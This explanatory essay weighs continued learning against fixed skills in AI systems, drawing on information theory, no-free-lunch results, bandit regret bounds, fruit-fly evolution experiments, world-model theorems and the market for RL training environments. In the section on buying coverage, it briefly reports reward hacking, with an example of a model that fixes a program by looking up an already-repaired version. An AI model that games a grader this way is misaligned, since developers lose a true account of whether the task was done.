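P(future) is the probability of a particular future for someone who has not seen the past, and P(future | past) is its probability for someone who has. A fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads whatever the earlier flips were, so the ratio of P(future | past) to P(future) is always 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the predictive information is 0 bits.

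Now take a road that is either clear or jammed each morning, and suppose that on nine mornings out of ten it is in the same state as the day before. In the long run it is clear half the time. Since only yesterday matters, the average needs just two terms, one for mornings when the road stays the same and one for mornings when it changes:

I_pred = 0.9 · log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

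Knowing tomorrow's traffic for certain would take 1 bit, so yesterday's traffic supplies about half of that. If the driver already knows the odds, a record of the previous thousand mornings adds nothing, even for predicting the distant future. The same calculation for other roads gives these values:

| Chance that the road is the same as yesterday | Predictive information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
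| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

A road that changes on nine mornings out of ten also has 0.53 bits, because a driver can predict it just as well by expecting the opposite of yesterday.

Low predictive information doesn't always mean that the future is hard to predict. A traffic light that everyone knows is always red has zero predictive information, like the fair coin, because nobody learns anything by watching it. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers, calls a constant output as trivial as a completely random one and places complex processes between the two. Similarly, a system gains nothing from experience in either of the two extreme worlds.

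In the road example, the driver knows the odds in advance. If she has to learn them, the predictive information in her observations keeps growing as she collects more. Bialek and colleagues show that for a process with K unknown numbers, N observations contain roughly (K/2) · log₂ N bits about the future. With a single unknown number, such as the chance that the road stays the same, each further bit takes four times as many observations. The raw data grows much faster, so the share that is useful for prediction shrinks towards zero.

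For some processes, predictive information grows faster, as a power of N, and Bialek and colleagues suspect that language is one of them. A reader can use spelling to guess the end of a long word, grammar to guess what sort of word comes next, and the first few pages of a book to guess the subject of the last few. Such processes always have much more to learn, so a system that stops learning loses more than it would on the road with two states.

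These results assume that the statistics of the process stay the same over time, but this still allows some kinds of change. In one simulation, Bialek and colleagues generated a billion binary symbols and reset the strength of the link between neighbouring symbols every 400,000 symbols. A learner could still work out the current strength from recent symbols because the resets followed a fixed rule. So the measure can handle chance, rare cases and orderly drift. But the formula needs a probability for every possible future, and nobody can supply one for an event that nobody has thought of.

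### No free lunch

If the past is sometimes a poor guide to the future, perhaps no method of learning from it is better than any other. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves a version of this claim. If we give equal weight to every possible problem and measure performance by counting mistakes on cases outside the training data, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average. People often cite this result, one of the "no free lunch" theorems, against the idea of a general learner.

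*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone guesses, on each of three mornings, whether breakfast will be tasty. Breakfast can be good or bad each day, so there are eight possible histories, and there are 128 possible methods of guessing from the earlier days. Whichever method is used, each breakfast can either match its guess or not, so one history makes the method right all three times, three make it right twice, three make it right once, and one makes it wrong every time. Averaged over the eight histories, the method is right half the time. This is true of guessing "tasty" every day, and even of always expecting the opposite of what has happened so far.

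Always guessing "tasty" is a fixed skill, and in this example no amount of learning would improve on it. Sceptics therefore can't use the theorem against fixed skills, because it counts just as much against systems that keep learning.

The average also depends on the peculiar assumption that all histories are equally likely. Under this assumption, the chance of a tasty breakfast is still one half after two thousand tasty breakfasts, because past breakfasts give no information about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert has not justified the assumption.

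In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) responds to this kind of criticism by saying that he never claimed all problems are equally likely. He uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms. He argues that anyone who calls an algorithm good has to assume something about which problems occur in the world. Saying that some problems are more common than others isn't enough, because the perverse method might do better on the common ones.

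Wolpert is right that the assumption needs stating, but the theorem gives no reason to doubt it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker result that doesn't depend on the uniform average. Any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. No such method can therefore always match the best one for the situation, but general intelligence in the limited sense used here doesn't require that.

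Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) go further in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* and try to say what the world's problems have in common. They measure complexity as Legg and Hutter do, by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data almost never have a short program. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. Real data can usually be shortened a great deal, which means they contain patterns for a learner to find.

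Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one kind of learner can find patterns in very different fields. They turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these pictures. The networks learned to make good predictions even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed a longer formula. Even untrained language models, with random weights, gave higher probability to simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity can handle many different problems, and that no-free-lunch theorems have little direct relevance to building one.

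This is a convincing reply to people who think the theorem rules out general learners, but it gives less support to the hope that fixed skills will last. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems that a learner can't generalise on from test cases that lie outside its training distribution, and their results are about the former. A world can stay simple and still change in a way that breaks a skill. In 1967 Sweden switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right. The new rule was as simple as the old one, but a car that could only drive on the left would soon have caused a crash.

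### Knight against Friedman

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people can't assign odds to some kinds of uncertainty. He reserved the word "risk" for cases where they can measure the chances, as an insurer can when it covers a million drivers. He wrote that a measurable uncertainty is so different from an unmeasurable one "that it is not in effect an uncertainty at all". The unmeasurable kind is now called Knightian uncertainty. People can't give it a probability because they don't know the possible outcomes. Lehman and colleagues, who quote Knight's remark, argue that machine learning mostly leaves out this kind of uncertainty. They also quote an example from John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the invention of the wheel, nobody could have discussed how likely it was, because anyone able to describe the wheel would have invented it.

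Milton Friedman, another economist, did not think Knight's distinction was valid. He held that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to "every conceivable event". One defence of this view is that people's choices imply probabilities. A driver who pays £50 a year to insure against a £5,000 mishap acts roughly as if its chance each year were at least 1%, even if she has never thought about the number.

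The word "conceivable" is a problem because a driver can't insure specifically against something that nobody can describe. A defender of Friedman could answer that the driver can still assign a probability, say 2% a year, to "something I haven't thought of". This is sensible, and people who keep savings for no particular purpose do something similar. A developer could use such a number to decide how much to spend on making a system cautious or able to learn, but it wouldn't help in choosing what to put in the training data.

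Poorly estimated odds are easy to mistake for Knightian uncertainty. Lehman and colleagues cite the 2007 mortgage crisis as an example of treating the world as if its risks were under control. The models behind the crisis assumed that large numbers of risky loans would not default together. But people could conceive of mass defaults, and a better estimate of the odds would have helped. In 1990, however, nobody could have estimated the odds of Pokémon Go, because nobody could conceive of it.

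The dispute over fixed skills depends little on which economist is right. Even if people can assign a probability to everything, developers need a description of a situation before they can train a system for it, and sometimes they won't have one. If Knight is right, a fixed skill still won't necessarily fail, because a car might brake correctly for a reason nobody foresaw.

### Keeping to the predictable parts

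A system that acts responds to the situations it meets, but it also has some choice about which ones it gets into.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows how little anyone could gain by trying to predict everything. It considers a simplified table where the ball bounces between three round discs without friction. Two paths that are a tiny distance apart strike the curved edge of a disc at slightly different angles and separate. By the next disc, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, where L is the gap between the discs and R is their radius. With a gap of 5 cm and a radius of 2 cm, the factor is at least 5. If the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is at least 5¹² times as large, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the ball might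 hit the middle of the next disc or miss it altogether.

Measuring more accurately extends the prediction only slightly. By the same formula, a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would let a player predict about three bounces ahead, and making it a million times more accurate would add fewer than nine more. Quantum mechanics rules out going much further, so even an arbitrarily intelligent player could not predict the ball's path for long. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's calculation, adds that one can often still predict other features of such motion, such as its statistics. A player might then know the odds of where the ball will end up, as a driver may know the odds that the car in front will brake.

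Some people are still much better at pinball than others. As Heninger describes it, professionals catch the ball with the flippers, hold it, and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They keep it away from the discs as much as they can. The way someone plays therefore partly determines how predictable the game is. A player who can avoid the bounces doesn't need to know where the ball would go after 12 of them.

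Sometimes an agent can also make a chaotic system predictable. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, normally swings in a way that nobody can predict for long. But according to *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a rapid vibration is enough to hold it upright. Railways similarly make transport more predictable by keeping trains on fixed tracks.

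People can arrange a warehouse or a railway to suit the machines that work there, so fixed skills have more scope than the sceptics' argument suggests. This works less well where other people also affect what happens. The players who beat OpenAI Five looked for the parts of the game where its skill failed. A driverless taxi can keep to streets that its developers have mapped, but roadworks can still change those streets.

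## When does continued learning beat a fixed skill?

When roadworks close a street, a driverless taxi that can learn a new route does better than one that can't, provided it learns the route before the roadworks end. While it is learning, it makes mistakes that a well-chosen fixed skill might have avoided. Whether continued learning works better than a fixed skill therefore depends on how long conditions stay the same compared with how long the system takes to learn them.

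### Long seasons and short ones

Suppose one of two actions is right for the whole of each season. A learner guesses for the first 4 rounds, getting half of them right on average, and then always chooses correctly. In a season of 20 rounds it gets 2 + 16 = 18 right, or 90%, so it beats any fixed action that is right in fewer than 90% of seasons. In a season of 5 rounds it gets 2 + 1 = 3 right, or 60%, so a fixed action that is right in 70% of seasons beats it.

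If the learner needs L rounds and the season lasts n, it loses L/2 rounds a season on average and scores 1 − L/(2n). A fixed action that is right in a share p of seasons scores p. The two draw level when

n = L / (2(1 − p))

and the learner wins in any longer season. The table gives this break-even length for the learner above and for one that is 100 times slower.

| Fixed action is right in | Break-even season, learner needs 4 rounds | Break-even season, learner needs 400 rounds |
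|---|---|---|
| 50% of seasons | 4 rounds | 400 rounds |
| 70% of seasons | 6.7 rounds | 667 rounds |
| 90% of seasons | 20 rounds | 2,000 rounds |
| 99% of seasons | 200 rounds | 20,000 rounds |

Bouchard's complaint about slow learning matters because a learner that is 100 times slower needs seasons 100 times as long, as the last column shows. AlphaStar learned more than 100 times slower than a professional, so letting it learn during a match would hardly ever have been worthwhile.

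The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the learner doesn't have to start by guessing. It could start with the action that is usually right and switch only if that turns out to be wrong. With an action that is right in 70% of seasons, it would get 0.7 × 4 + 1 = 3.8 rounds out of 5 right, or 76%, which beats both the guessing learner and the fixed action. If learning had no drawbacks, a learner with a good starting skill would never do worse than the skill alone in this example. In practice, learning uses computing power, and a system may learn something false. If these drawbacks outweighed the learner's advantage of six percentage points, the fixed action would be the better choice again.

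### Which flies evolved to learn

Biologists have studied the same question in animals, with generations in place of seasons. In 1991 David Stephens refined the common view that learning is an adaptation to changing environments, arguing that it matters when the change happens. According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, he concluded that learning is an advantage when conditions differ between generations but are regular within each one. If conditions stay the same across generations, evolution can build in the right behaviour, so the animal doesn't need to learn it. If they vary without any pattern during an animal's life, there is nothing to learn. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, likewise say that the environment must not change too fast relative to how fast the animal learns.

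Learning can also be useful when conditions change during a lifetime. According to *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, an animal whose surroundings stay the same for life should do most of its learning early, because further observations soon add little. If its surroundings keep changing, it should often give more weight to recent experience and be able to overwrite what it learned when young.

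This theory is hard to test on wild animals because nobody knows what conditions their ancestors faced. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, avoided this problem by controlling the conditions of fruit flies for 30 generations. The flies encountered two flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they chose which jelly to lay their eggs on, with no quinine in either. The experimenters treated one jelly as the right choice in each generation and bred the next generation from the eggs laid on it.

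They independently varied fixity and reliability. Fixity was how consistently the same jelly was the right one from generation to generation. Reliability was how often the quinine had been in the wrong jelly, so that a fly that remembered the taste and avoided that jelly would choose correctly. A fly with an inborn preference for the usual jelly is right at a rate set by fixity, and a fly that follows its experience is right at a rate set by reliability, so learning should evolve when reliability is higher than fixity. For example, learning is better if experience is a correct guide 90% of the time and the same jelly is right in 60% of generations, but ignoring experience is better if the two figures are swapped. As in the seasons comparison, the learner's score is compared with the fixed action's score, here reliability with fixity.

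The flies evolved much as the model predicted. They became better learners where experience was reliable and the right jelly kept changing, but selection worked against learning where experience was unreliable and the right jelly seldom changed. So whether a changing environment favours learning depends on the kind of change.

Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), also describes a 40-generation experiment in which either smells or colours could be the reliable guide. Flies whose ancestors could rely on smells became better at learning about smells, and the same was true of colours. Dunlap and Stephens (2014) call this prepared learning in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*. The flies inherited which kind of evidence to attend to, but each fly still had to learn in its own lifetime what that evidence meant.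 A developer can similarly train in whatever stays constant and leave the system to learn the rest in use.

*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* instead varied the length of life in a computer simulation. The simulated animals lived for either 500 or 50 time steps and needed about 20 to learn efficiently. Learning evolved less readily in the short-lived animals. By the seasons formula, a learner that guesses for 20 steps scores 98% over 500 steps but only 80% over 50. When the short-lived animals did evolve to learn, they spent fewer steps on it, but a larger share of their lives.

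In the simulation, a short life put learning at the greatest disadvantage when change was slow or small, because evolution could then partly keep up by adjusting inborn behaviour from one generation to the next. Developers can similarly keep an AI system up to date by retraining it. Each version may have fixed skills, but if conditions change over years, releasing a new version every few months can keep up with them. This works for changes that are slow and appear in the developers' data, but it can't help a taxi deal with a street that closed this morning.

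The comparison with animals has limits. An animal's offspring don't inherit what it learned, whereas engineers can copy what one machine has learned to thousands of others, so the benefits are more likely to outweigh the effort of learning. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) also points out that the biological models define change differently. A rate of change in one model may therefore not correspond to a rate in another.

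### The price of a changing world

Machine-learning researchers have used a model called the multi-armed bandit to work out how much even the best learner must lose when conditions keep changing. In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one of K arms and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It sees only the reward from the arm it pulled, so it has to divide its pulls between trying other arms and using the one that looks best. Its regret is how much less it earns, on average, than an oracle that always knows which arm is currently best.

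Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the expected rewards change as often as they like but limit the total amount of change. After each round they take the largest change in any arm's expected reward, and they add these up over all the rounds. The sum may not exceed a budget V. They prove that the lowest regret any learner can guarantee in the worst case is of the order of

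(K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

and they describe a method that comes close to it. Dividing by T gives the loss per round, which is of the order of (K · V / T)^(1/3). With two arms and a budget of 3, and leaving out the constant, this comes to about 0.13 over 3,000 rounds and 0.05 over 40,000. As long as the budget stays the same, a good learner's average loss shrinks towards zero, so in the long run it does almost as well as the oracle.

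If the budget grows in proportion to time, V/T stays the same and so does the guaranteed loss per round, so the learner's average reward never reaches the oracle's, however long it runs. To prove the bound, Besbes and colleagues construct a world rather like the seasons example. They divide time into batches and draw one good arm at random for each, so nothing learned in one batch helps in the next. They make the good arm better than the others by so little that no learner can reliably identify it before the batch ends.

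Despite this bound, continued learning can beat a fixed skill. In the seasons example, each change in the right action uses up one unit of the budget, so the total grows in proportion to time. With seasons of 20 rounds, the learner keeps losing 10% of the rounds forever, while a fixed action that is right in 70% of seasons keeps losing 30%. The bound compares learners with an oracle that nobody can build, and a learner can fall short of that oracle forever and still beat every fixed action.

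The bound also applies to the worst case, and a world can change a lot in predictable ways. If the right action alternated from one season to the next, the budget would again grow in proportion to time, but a learner that noticed the pattern could be right from the first round of every season. V measures how much the world changes, while predictive information, described earlier, measures how much of the future can be predicted from the past. A system needs to learn anew only about changes it could not have predicted.

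A learner in a changing world must also decide how much to forget. An estimate based on a few recent rounds is unreliable because of chance, and one based on many rounds may be out of date. The method proposed by Besbes and colleagues handles this crudely, by discarding everything it has learned and restarting at regular intervals. For two arms over 5,000 rounds, their formula gives a restart about every 157 rounds if the budget is 3 and about every 70 if the budget is 10. Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that gentler versions, such as keeping only a sliding window of recent rounds or gradually giving older rounds less weight, also reach the best possible order of regret.

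Besbes and colleagues' formula for the interval includes V, so the designer has to know roughly how much the world will change before choosing how fast the system should forget. If change comes mostly from surprises, like the unforeseen events in the previous section, the designer may have no good estimate of V.

### Is the world always bigger than the agent?

In these examples, learning continues because the world keeps changing. In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that an agent may need to keep learning even if the world stays the same. They hypothesize that in many problems the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent can't observe all of it or store the right action for every situation. They therefore recommend that the agent continually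 adjust to whatever part of the world it is in (tracking) rather than settle on one final way of behaving (converging).

A hypothetical delivery robot can remember only one rule about which side of the road to use. It alternates each month between France and England. Neither country changes its rule, but any fixed rule the robot follows will be right only half the time. If it updates its rule each time it changes country, it will almost always be right.

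With enough memory for two rules and a way to tell the countries apart, the robot could settle on a final policy and stop learning. But Javed and Sutton don't expect bigger computers to solve the problem in general, because the world contains other agents and computers, which become more complex at the same time.

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a paper in economic theory, shows when the extra memory helps by comparing how fast a decision-maker's memory grows with how fast the problem's complexity grows. If memory grows faster, the world is "small", and the best possible learner's performance approaches that of an ideal reasoner. If memory grows no faster than complexity, the world is "big" and the gap doesn't close. Under a further assumption, performance eventually gets worse even though the learner has more memory than before. So a world that is too complex for an agent today may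 not always be, and the answer to the dispute about larger models depends on whether memory or complexity grows faster on the tasks people care about.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) criticises earlier work for putting explicit limits on the agent. Such limits can be ad hoc and may prevent researchers from finding out what a larger agent could do. It instead treats the agent as a small program running inside the same computer that simulates its world. It proves that such an agent is always constrained, whatever its capacity, and that its situation is equivalent to seeing only part of a world with infinitely many states.

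The proof makes it harder to dismiss the hypothesis as applying only to small computers, but it doesn't show how much the constraint hurts an agent's performance. A warehouse robot is also part of a world far too large for it to represent, but it can ignore nearly all of that world. The hypothesis matters most for agents that must handle whatever situations arise, and the dispute over general intelligence is about agents of that kind.

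Good experiments on this question are scarce. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) say in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that the artificial environments researchers use to test continual learning contain unnatural shifts and don't faithfully represent a small agent in a big world. A system that does well in them may have learned to handle a kind of change that rarely happens.

### What an agent has to know

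Suppose an agent does cope with changing conditions. Two theorems concern what it must then have learned.

The first is about causal models, which represent what affects what, and how strongly. An agent that decides each morning whether to take an umbrella might notice that rain tends to follow when the barometer falls. This correlation is good enough until someone drops the barometer and the needle sticks at "low". An agent that knows only the correlation will then keep taking an umbrella in dry weather, but one that knows the barometer only indicates the weather will disregard it from then on.

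*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that does well enough under a large enough set of such shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the things that determine its success. The smaller its regret, the more accurate the model must be, and an agent that always acts optimally must have the exact model. The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for getting wet and 3 for carrying an umbrella, so the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 30%. The agent can't see the sky, it never rains without clouds, and an experimenter controls the share of mornings that are cloudy. If the agent starts taking the umbrella once that share passes 50%, it is acting as if clouds bring rain 60% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. By varying other conditions and noting when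 the agent's choice changes, the experimenter can work out the rest of the model.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its payoff, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. No single decision can be best under every condition, since the agent could then always make that decision and would need no model. The agent must do well under changes to each relevant variable and under mixtures of those changes. Its behaviour must also respond to the shift that has occurred, though the theorem doesn't specify how the agent finds out about it. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems but not all, because in a few the numbers happen to cancel out.

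The first assumption is a serious restriction, because most agents act to change something. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in the overview *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to decisions that do affect such variables.

The second theorem is about agents that pursue goals over many steps. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt prove that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of such goals must have learned a world model, meaning one that predicts what each action will lead to in each situation. Again they recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot faces a door that sometimes sticks, and must choose between two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If the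 robot prefers "more than k" up to about k = 6 and "at most k" from then on, it is acting as if the door opens roughly seven times in ten.

The agent's model must be more accurate the more steps its goals involve and the less often it fails at them. The upper bound on the model's error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, so goals 100 times as long imply a model about ten times as accurate. An agent that looks only one step ahead needs no such model, because it can choose the best action without knowing where that action leads.

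The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see its current state and can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the environment's probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where the agent sees only part of its environment and where randomness plays a role. The assumption of unchanging probabilities matters most for the dispute over fixed skills, because an agent that can reach a wide range of goals in one stable world may not cope when that world changes.

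The first theorem gives sceptics some support, because a system that has learned only correlations, however many, will fail under some of the shifts. But neither theorem requires the agent to have learned its model after deployment. Training could have supplied the whole model in advance, and an agent with fixed weights could use it for as long as it remained accurate. The theorems also don't rule out that training on many separate skills produces such a model.

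How long a model learned in training stays accurate depends on the kind of change. The first theorem covers changes to variables already in the model, such as a broken barometer, an unusually cloudy month or, in a driving model that includes inattentive pedestrians, a sudden crowd of Pokémon Go players. If the right response depends on something the model leaves out, the agent has to add it, and neither theorem covers how it might do so.

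A learner with a complete model of its world still has things to find out after training. The learner in the seasons example could know everything about how its world works from the start, including the number of actions, the length of a season and how often each action is right. It would still have to spend the first few rounds of each season finding out which action is right in it, because that was not settled when its training ended.

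## Could a large enough collection of skills cover whatever comes up?

Developers could try to answer the sceptics' premise about novelty by training a system on so many kinds of task that hardly anything it meets is new. The system's skills would still be fixed. Whether this works depends on how much a large collection of skills still misses and how fast new kinds of task appear.

### Estimating what is missing

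It may seem impossible to measure how much a collection misses, since nobody has a list of the missing items. But Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way during the Second World War, while they were working on German ciphers. The Good–Turing estimate uses the kinds that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next task is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

The chance that the next task is of an unseen kind is about N₁/N, where N is the number of tasks observed so far and N₁ is how many of them were the only one of their kind. If an office has logged 10,000 tasks and 600 of them were the only one of their kind, that chance is about 600/10,000, or 6%.

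To see why, suppose that a task picked at random from the log had arrived last. It would have been new to the office if no other task in the log was of its kind, which is true of 600 of the 10,000 tasks. If the mix of tasks stays the same, the next one has about a 6% chance of being new.

If the collection covers 94% of tasks, a worker who does 30 independent tasks a day will meet at least one it doesn't cover on about 84% of days (1 − 0.94³⁰). Patel's definition of AGI requires a system to automate 95% of knowledge work jobs completely. A system that could do 94% of the tasks in every job would completely automate hardly any of them, though it would leave a human colleague only about two tasks a day.

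More data will reduce the 6%, but how quickly depends on how many rare kinds there are. The number of different words in a body of text grows very roughly with the square root of its length. If office tasks behave the same way, a log 100 times as long contains ten times as many kinds, and the chance that the next task is an unseen kind falls to a tenth.

| Tasks in the log | Kinds seen | Chance that the next task is of an unseen kind | Days with at least one unseen kind |
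|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 6% | 84% |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 100 million | 120,000 | 0.06% | 2% |

The figures depend on how finely one sorts the tasks, and could range from every task being new, if each invoice is its own kind, to none being new, if all office work is a single kind. A kind should sensibly cover the range of tasks over which a fixed skill works, but the two sides disagree about how broad that range is. Unseen kinds also tend to come in bunches, for example when a worker starts a new project, so they would disrupt fewer days than the calculation gives.

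The estimate also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose that each month 0.5% of the work shifts to kinds that didn't exist before, because a firm changes its software or a government changes the tax rules. If a system's training data are six months old, at least 3% of its tasks are of unseen kinds, and our worker meets one on 60% of days. Training on another 100 million old tasks wouldn't help, because none of them would be of the new kinds. The minimum share of unseen tasks is roughly the share of work that shifts to new kinds each month, multiplied by the age of the data in months. Developers can't do much about how fast work changes, so they can lower this minimum only by training on newer data.

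### Buying coverage

To cover more skills, AI companies now buy training material on a large scale, mostly RL environments and worked examples by experts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for an FAQ published by Epoch AI, a research institute. One environment they describe is a copy of Excel. The model gets a prompt to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grading program compares the result with a reference solution. One such environment may support hundreds of tasks.

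Their interviewees mostly priced a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Buyers who want a task or environment to themselves pay four or five times as much. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments over the next year.

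The number of suppliers has grown accordingly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster). Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade training tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers. That figure comes from 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At Scale AI, another supplier, reinforcement learning grew from less than a quarter of the training work to more than half in about six months, its head of product for RL environments told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*.

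At these prices, if a model needs 100 practice tasks for each kind, at $1,000 apiece, the tasks for all the kinds seen would cost $120 million for the first row of the table, $1.2 billion for the second and $12 billion for the third. If Mechanize, one of the suppliers, is right that each task also uses about $2,400 of computing power during training, the totals rise to about $400 million, $4 billion and $40 billion. The largest companies could afford the second row. The third would cost roughly double the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026.

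The estimate could be much too high, because skills overlap and a model that has learned one spreadsheet program needs less practice on the next. It could also be too low, because many tasks on the market are bad. A model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In an example from Barber and Denain, a model asked to repair a program looks up a later version that people had already fixed. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always completes. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the trade, reports that model makers have started to test whether the data they buy improves their models, and that they blacklist some suppliers whose data doesn't.

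### If they could learn, why train them?

Dwarkesh Patel based an argument on this business in December 2025. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, building skills into them beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not near. People don't have to practise every program they might use before starting work, so a model that learned as people do wouldn't have to either. He inferred from the spending that the companies expect models to keep generalising poorly and learning poorly on the job.

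His best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning, so "we could easily train for that". Patel thought this missed the point. A person is useful because nobody has to build a training pipeline for the way her lab prepares slides, and then another for the next small task.

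The example depends on what a pipeline costs. Suppose the biologist spends 20 minutes a day on the dots and her time is worth $60 an hour, so a classifier would save $20 a day. If it costs $10,000 to build, it pays for itself after 500 working days, or about two years, provided the lab doesn't change its stain or microscope in the meantime. At $200, it would pay for itself in two weeks. As in the seasons example, whether adapting is worthwhile depends on how long conditions last compared with what it takes to adapt to them. Patel is right about a world where each pipeline needs engineers, but if software could build one cheaply overnight, the researcher's reply would be good.

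Each half of the dilemma is weaker than it seems. Skills acquired beforehand would still help a model that can learn, because a learner that starts with a good skill makes fewer mistakes while it adapts, just as people usually go to school before they learn on the job. And a company that expected models to learn on the job in three years would still pay $20,000 for a copied website that improved its product next quarter. So the spending is evidence of what companies expect in the next year or two, but much weaker evidence of what they expect over the next ten. Patel himself forecasts AGI within a decade or two, and he aims his dilemma at people who expect it sooner.

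The argument has some force within that range. When Patel put a version of it to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Amodei acknowledged "a genuine puzzle here" but added that it might not matter.

The cost of training a skill might not matter, partly because every copy of the model can use a skill once it has been trained. If training a skill requires a $20,000 replica of a website and a million people use the skill, the replica costs two cents per user. But Patel thinks most jobs require company-specific skills, and their cost can't be spread across so many users.

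Some firms do pay for custom training. Kourabi and Patel describe start-ups that train small models on a client's tasks, such as creating or closing tickets in its project-tracking software. But in January 2026, Kourabi and Patel considered OpenAI's version of this service too unstable and expensive for most customers. The start-ups charged about a fifth as much and often lost money. This supports Dwarkesh Patel's view of the costs, at least in early 2026.

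The practice may matter more than the skills it teaches. A commenter on Patel's essay suggests that training in enough varied environments could teach a model to work out what to do in unfamiliar situations, much as pretraining taught it common sense. The environments would then be worth buying even if nobody needed the particular skills, but only experiments can show whether varied practice does this.

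### Automating AI research first

The most ambitious reply is that the companies need only enough skills to automate AI research. The automated researchers would then invent a better way of learning, so nobody would have to cover the other jobs in advance. Patel finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic learning abilities could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that the companies' purchases don't fit this plan, since an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint.

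The PowerPoint argument is weak because a company can sell office software to pay for its research. The other objection relies on an intuition that a system can't invent an ability it lacks, but people designed aeroplanes without being able to fly themselves.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a fuller version of the plan. Forethought agrees that trained networks generalise badly, but argues that the method used to train them may generalise well. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, produced networks that mastered each game. So if automated researchers developed an efficient learning method on computer tasks, it might also work for accountancy or nursing. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the method would have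 more than 300 years of experience of each occupation to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would then learn most of the work in competitive industries within about a year.

Forethought also concedes to the sceptics that RL still seems to generalise only to a limited extent, so automating AI research may require practice material for most parts of a large and varied job. The job would also change as the AI made discoveries. Today's models know the standard network designs from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, but none of these would exist for a technique that an AI invented last week. An automated researcher would therefore keep creating new kinds of task for itself, and could become worse than people at using its own discoveries. Forethought proposes that AI could write the missing practice material itself. It expects this and similar problems to slow progress, but probably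 not to more than double the time it takes.

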